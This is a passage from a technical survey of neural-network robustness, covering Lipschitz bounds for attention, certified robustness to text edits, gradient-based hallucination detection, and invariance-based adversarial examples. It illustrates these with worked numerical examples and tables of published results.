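One can always make an image perturbation smaller, which makes the derivative-based estimate more accurate. But replacing a token changes its embedding from e to e′, and the vocabulary fixes the length of e′ − e. The error from curvature grows roughly with the square of that length.

A classifier might use a two-number embedding (u, v) for each word to decide whether a film review is positive. Suppose the margin for "positive" depends on one word as 3 tanh(3u) + 0.1v, where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. An editor then replaces "superb", at (1, 0.5), with "sublime", at (−0.2, 0.9).

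| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| margin with "superb" | 3.04 |
| gradient at "superb" | (0.089, 0.1), length 0.13 |
| distance to the boundary, estimated as margin/gradient | 23 |
| length of the swap | 1.26 |
| margin with "sublime", linear estimate | 2.97 |
| margin with "sublime", actual | −1.52 |

The gradient is small because tanh is saturated at "superb". The swap crosses the steep part of the curve and changes the answer, even though the linear estimate puts the boundary about 18 times as far away as the swap moves the input.

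The derivative can also overstate how vulnerable a model is. If the margin falls steeply in a direction where no token embedding lies, the gradient is large, but no single token swap can exploit it.

Typos and rephrasings are harder to describe as a difference of embeddings. A misspelled word may split into several tokens, which changes the number of vectors and shifts the position of every later token. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) therefore compares the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, which are the vectors the model computes from them. To first order, the log-probability of a given next token changes by its gradient with respect to the hidden state times the difference between the two states. This estimate, too, is reliable only if the model represents the two prompts similarly.

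### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant would limit the effect of an input change of any size, but the standard transformer, the design behind most language models, doesn't have one because of its attention layers. These layers combine information from different tokens. Each layer multiplies the tokens' vectors by learned matrices, then takes the dot product of each token's vector with every token's vector. A softmax turns these products into weights, and each token's output is the weighted average of the vectors.

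Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the slope of this operation has no upper limit. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the learned matrices are all 1:

1. Set one token to 0. Its dot product with every token is 0, so all the weights are equal and its output is the plain average.
2. Move that token slightly. Its dot products with large positive and large negative tokens now differ, so the weights shift from one group to the other.
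3. The more spread out the other tokens are, the faster this shift changes the output. For N tokens, the slope at 0 is the variance of all the tokens plus 1/N.

With tokens 0, 1 and −1, the slope is 1. With 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with 0, 100 and −100 it is about 6,667.

Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) describes this as a minor restriction, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that transformers also normalise the vectors entering each attention layer, which limits their size. For bounded inputs, they prove that the constant grows at most as √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, the local constant grew only as about n^(1/4). At that rate, lengthening a text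 from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the local constant by about 3, compared with 10 if it grew as √n. It did grow as √n on inputs they constructed to make attention as sensitive as possible, but these were sequences of vectors, not text.

Normalisation has a similar problem. Brau and colleagues note that its slope grows without limit as the numbers within a token's vector become equal.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a local bound that also depends on how each token distributes its attention. The bound contains the norm of the softmax's Jacobian, which reaches 1/2 when two tokens share the attention equally. The norm is close to zero when one token receives nearly all the attention, or when very many tokens share it evenly. Penalizing this norm made image transformers more robust on small data sets. But concentrated attention,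 like the saturated tanh in the film example, has a small derivative, and swapping a word may still change the input enough to move the attention to another token.

### Replacing or constraining attention

Kim and colleagues transform both vectors with the same matrix and replace their dot product with the negative squared distance between them. The resulting layer's global ℓ2 constant grows no faster than √N log N. Brau and colleagues describe other substitutes, including LipsFormer, which uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the normalisation. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

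Enforcing a small Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models with 145 million parameters to predict internet text. A model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. The model that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

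The bound of 10²⁶⁴ for that last model is useless as a certificate, but the model's true constant is probably far smaller, because the bound combines worst cases layer by layer. On one batch of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

### Certificates that count edits

A Lipschitz constant measured between embeddings doesn't directly give the number of typos that are safe. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures input changes in edits instead. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. The margin certificate then becomes margin/G edits, rounded down, where G is the most that one edit can change the gap between two logits. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, the prediction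 is certified against any two edits.

LipsLev bounds G for convolutional networks whose tokens are single characters. Multiplying the layers' constants requires a distance that also applies to the sequences of vectors inside the network, so LipsLev uses the ERP distance, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors. The embedding layer's constant is then the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. The bound therefore allows for the largest change in the embeddings that any edit can cause, so it doesn't depend on the gradient at the original text.

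During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1. The table gives accuracy on topic classification (AG-News), film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and fake-news detection. Each row uses the norm that gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Data set | No edits | One edit, every variant checked | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
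| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

Because text is discrete, a program can check every single edit, which is impossible for image perturbations. The third column therefore gives the exact robust accuracy. An AG-News text has up to 85,686 single-edit variants, and checking them took 29 seconds per text on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for the certificate. With two edits, there are too many variants to check.

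The certificates are fairly loose except on Fake-News, and the constraint lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, unconstrained networks classified 86% to 89% of sentences correctly but had no certified predictions. Constrained networks classified 63% to 67% correctly and certified 7% to 11%. Always giving the same answer would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Besides the problem with attention, Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that nobody has a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, the program that groups characters into tokens.

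Randomised smoothing avoids both problems, because it works with any classifier. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) randomly deletes tokens from many copies of a text, classifies what remains and takes a vote. Suppose each token is deleted with probability 0.9 and an edit replaces two tokens. Both replacements are deleted with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which leaves the same text as if there had been no edit. The edit can therefore change at most 19% of the votes, so a class that originally won 95% keeps at least 76%. By the same reasoning, the class keeps a majority after up to five replacements.

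Long texts can lose more tokens and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate to the text's length. Huang and colleagues report that this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, allowing a sixth replacement multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million, so 30 orders of magnitude would be only about five more replacements.

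### Gradient sensitivity as a sign of factual error

Other researchers use sensitivity to look for wrong answers. Asking a model the same question several times exposes errors on which it is unsure, but not errors that it repeats with confidence. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose that well-supported facts lie in flat regions of the loss and persistent errors in sharply curved ones. Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS), has four steps:

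1. Let the model answer, and pick out the main name in the answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that name with respect to the weights of the last transformer block, treating the answer as correct.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the question's embeddings and compute the gradient again.
4. Multiply the size of the first gradient by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two.

This is not an input gradient. It measures how far noise in the input turns the gradient with respect to the weights.

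Liew and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the factual results for Llama-3-8B. "Consistent" covers only questions on which five sampled answers agreed in meaning.

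| Data set | All, EPGS | All, best rival | Consistent, EPGS | Consistent, best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.813 | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.678 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| Natural Questions | 0.771 | 0.697 | 0.766 | 0.761 |

EPGS was ahead throughout, but its lead on consistent answers was substantial only on SQuAD. For these figures, Liew and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its meaning was close enough to the reference. When they scored word overlap instead, two other methods beat EPGS on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B. Liew and colleagues describe EPGS as insensitive to the noise level, varying by less than 2%, but their SQuAD results for Llama-2-7B range from 0.69 to 0.80.

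To check the explanation, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights for 50 correct and 50 persistently wrong answers. On average, it was 2.5 times as large for the wrong answers, and its correlation with EPGS was 0.855. Confidence may account for part of that correlation, because the gradient and the Hessian both shrink as the probability of the answer approaches 1, and the sample only required a probability above 80%, so confidence could still vary. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because a standard measure based on token probabilities scored only 0.54 to 0.66 on the consistent answers.

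The score measures brittleness, which is only correlated with falsehood. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag rare but true facts, which a model may also have memorised from few examples.

### Stability of the next token

Liu and colleagues measure stability directly with the Token Constraint Bound, which is a chosen tolerance divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the final hidden state. To first order, any change in the hidden state smaller than the bound changes the probabilities by no more than the tolerance.

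The squared norm has an exact formula,

sum over tokens of pᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − w̄‖²

where pᵢ is a token's probability, wᵢ is its vector in the output layer and w̄ is the average of those vectors weighted by probability. The norm is small when one token has nearly all the probability, but also when many tokens share it. Suppose the output vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With a tolerance of 1, two tokens at 50% each give a bound of 2, while 100 tokens at 1% each give a bound of 10. In both cases the top tokens are tied, so the slightest change can decide which one wins.

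The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the same pattern. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of competing tokens and −0.40 with the margin. A high bound therefore usually meant that no single token was clearly the most likely. The bound rose with the margin only among 360 prompts chosen for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

The bound was still useful for choosing prompts. Prompts selected for both accuracy and a high bound reached 72% accuracy, which fell to 65% in the worst case when the prompts were perturbed. For prompts selected by the probability of the right answer, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%.

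A high bound does not indicate whether the model's answer is correct. On one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the model was always right with the original prompt, and the bound was 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question made the model always wrong and raised the bound to 47. A prompt with an instruction but no worked examples also made it always wrong, with a bound of 49,450. This prompt raised the margin from 3.3 to 11.3, which alone would raise the bound about 3,000-fold through saturation.

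Saturation may also explain why the performance of EPGS depends on which layer its gradients come from. When Liew and colleagues used the output layer of Llama-2-7B instead of the last transformer block, the AUROC fell to 0.51 on SQuAD and 0.49 on Natural Questions, which is no better than chance.

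## When insensitivity is itself the error

A classifier that answers "cat" to every input has a derivative of zero everywhere, and no perturbation can change its prediction. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certified radius likewise shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong at an input therefore stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

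Robust accuracy reveals the constant classifier's errors, but it applies the original input's label to the whole ball. If the correct label changes somewhere inside the ball, a network has to misclassify that part to count as robust.

### A radius that reaches past the true boundary

Suppose a frost alarm should sound whenever the temperature is below 0°C. The thermometer reads 1°C, and the designer requires the alarm's output to be stable within 2 degrees of any reading. The alarm must then stay silent from −1°C to 3°C, so it will miss any frost between −1°C and 0°C. Its derivative is zero at 1°C, and that flatness causes the error.

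The same reasoning applies to any classifier. If a classifier is right at an input and its certified radius is larger than the distance to the true class boundary, the certificate proves that it is wrong somewhere within that radius.

A test set may not reveal the error. If every recorded reading is either −5°C or below, or 1°C or above, a frost alarm that sounds below −2°C classifies all of them correctly, even if each one moves by up to 2 degrees. Its robust accuracy is 100%, yet it misses every frost between −2°C and 0°C. If the test set also included a reading of −1°C, no alarm could achieve 100% robust accuracy. It would have to sound from −3°C to 1°C for that reading and stay silent from −1°C to 3°C for a reading of 1°C, and those ranges overlap.

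Reducing the radius to 1 degree removes the error, but that radius is smaller than necessary at −5°C, where the alarm could safely be stable over almost 5 degrees. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes this problem with using one radius for all inputs, and its goal is instead as much robustness at each input as accuracy allows.

### Different pictures with identical outputs

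An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input whose correct class has changed although the network's output has not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea and built such examples with an invertible network, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignores the rest. The construction has three steps:

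1. Run two images through the network.
2. Combine the logits of the first image with the ignored numbers of the second.
3. Run the network backwards to turn the combined list into an image.

The result looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 28.7% for VGG19. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one image until its logits nearly matched another's.

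Some insensitivity is unavoidable. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so at every input, a network with 1,000 logits has at least 149,528 independent directions in which the derivative of every logit is zero. This is harmless if those directions change only the lighting or background. In Jacobsen and colleagues' network, the ignored numbers also determined which object a person saw. They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but does not encourage the network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes.

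These changes have no size limit, which weakens the comparison with ordinary adversarial examples. The new image is equally a misclassified picture of the second object. But the construction lets an attacker produce such errors for almost any pair of images.

Much of this insensitivity seems to be specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that images made to match the late layers of a single network are unrecognisable to people, but found that images made to match several convolutional networks at once could look natural.

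Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ2 distance of about 16 while keeping a ResNet-18's prediction correct and its confidence near 1. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the altered images. Adversarial training did not make the attack harder. However, Gaussian noise with the same ℓ2 norm reduced the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, and the human test had only five participants. Most of the altered images become noise rather than another class, so the ResNet-18's high confidence is more clearly wrong than its label.

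### Digits that change class within the limit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance-based examples inside the balls used to measure robustness. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the test digit towards that image, either changing every pixel by up to a fixed limit or changing only a few pixels by any amount.

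Forty people labelled the altered images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original label. The last two columns of the table show how often a network's prediction matched the new label on the images from successful attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digit | Attack succeeded | Ordinary network agreed | Network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed |
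| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 26 of 784 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network had 92% robust accuracy by the usual measure at a limit of 0.3. Yet it misclassified every image that people saw as a different digit after a change within that limit. The 0.3 row covers only about 21 images, so its percentages are rough, but the ordinary network did better in all three rows.

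One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. At a limit of 0.4, this changed people's answer for 88% of them. Tramèr and colleagues tested the hand-made and automatic images on a network published in 2019 with a proof that it kept at least 87% accuracy at that limit. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-made images and 63% of the automatic ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that the original label stayed right for every image within the limit.

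Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often, even when the training limit was smaller than the change to the test images. For example, a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust training could increase this kind of error. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found that adversarially trained networks stayed confident across large regions well beyond their training limit.

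Tramèr and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental because a norm doesn't measure differences in meaning. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. A network stable to every perturbation of length 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one stable only to shorter perturbations may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

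A better distance measure would avoid this, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would place every image closer to the others in its class than to any image from another class. One could then classify any image correctly by taking one example from each class and finding the closest.

The argument proves that some errors are unavoidable when the radius is too large, but not that training at a small radius must cause them. The evidence that it does comes from the MNIST experiments, where the data may encourage the errors. For instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and still does so after changes of 0.4, so a network can rely on it and still do well on the test set. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did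 worse than the ordinary network.

### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 limit

The MNIST limits are large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked whether the smaller limit usually used for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is safe. They used an adversarially trained network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack.

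Too few raters could still recognise the original class in 727 of these AutoAttack images, so the images were judged invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same class as the network. AutoAttack had in effect turned those 39% into images of a different object, but the benchmark still counted the network's answers as errors.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they correctly classify every image the network does. This estimate is rough because it relies on so few raters, all from the research team. It also depends on the network, because attacks on less robust networks usually need only faint changes that people can ignore.

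### The reply from class separation

Robustness and accuracy need not conflict if the classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even under any perturbation smaller than r.

Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An input's distance to its own class is zero, and its distance to any other class is at least 2r. If the input moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the prediction stays the same. Each distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the classifier doesn't need steep slopes.

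Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. The last column gives half that distance, which is the largest radius the theorem allows.

| Data set | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
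| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Such images are rare in other data sets too. For example, *OCCAM* (2024) found 8 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 ImageNet images.

This counters the claim that accuracy and robust accuracy must conflict on these data sets, but it doesn't establish that the right answer is constant within each ball. Tramèr and colleagues changed people's answers for 21% of MNIST digits with changes of 0.3, which is less than the 0.369 in the table. Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid CIFAR-10 images at 0.031, less than a third of the 0.106. The data sets don't contain the images in between, just as the frost alarm's records had no readings between −5°C and 1°C. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances between the available images, not all the images that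 could occur.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming that some images have uncertain labels. Requiring stable predictions spreads that uncertainty to nearby inputs, and they estimate that no CIFAR-10 classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49%. This estimate is probably too low, since Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack can miss errors.

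Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which the label depends on a long pattern of +1s and −1s through an arbitrary rule. One extra coordinate also reveals the label, but its value is tiny. A classifier that uses this coordinate is perfectly accurate, but a small perturbation can erase the information it relies on. A robust classifier has to learn the rule pattern by pattern. With 1,000 training examples and 65,536 possible patterns, average robust accuracy is below 51%, barely better than guessing.

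Forcing a network to be too flat can also make it less robust, as the tightest Lipschitz limits did. Yang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with TRADES and raised the weight on stability from 1 to 6. The network's estimated local Lipschitz constant fell from 9.7 to 2.9, but its accuracy under attacks of size 0.1 also fell, from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger network became flatter without losing accuracy under attack, so the small one probably lacked the capacity to be both flat and accurate.

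The most recent result concerns how much accuracy a classifier loses by being robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most robust two-class classifier for perturbations of size ε with the most accurate possible classifier. If the classifier can take any form, their decision boundaries are at most order ε or √ε apart, depending on how regular the accurate classifier's boundary is. Halving ε halves the first bound and reduces the second by about 29%.

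### What a norm and a radius assume

Claiming robustness within a radius of ε means assuming that no perturbation of that size changes the right answer at any tested input, and that all perturbations of equal norm are equally harmless. Training with a gradient penalty relies on a similar assumption, because the penalty reduces the slope even in directions that turn one class into another.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each changed the image by 240/255 in ℓ∞ but left the fruit recognisable, while a fourth change of the same size turned the fruit into something else. Any ℓ∞ ball around the photograph that contains the first three altered images also contains the fourth.

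They propose measuring a perturbation by how far it moves the input towards another class, as a fraction of the distance to that class's boundary. For the frost alarm at 1°C, a fall of half a degree would score 0.5 and a rise of 10 degrees would score zero. For images, they estimate the directions towards other classes from training examples of those classes, so the measure may miss changes of class that the training data do not represent.

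The right limit is even less obvious for data that people can't judge by eye. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studied neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, partly from their connections. Most nodes have few connections, so changing only a few can replace a node's entire neighbourhood. On artificial graphs with known correct labels, the neural networks often kept their predictions after the correct label had changed, an error that a standard robustness test would have counted as a success.
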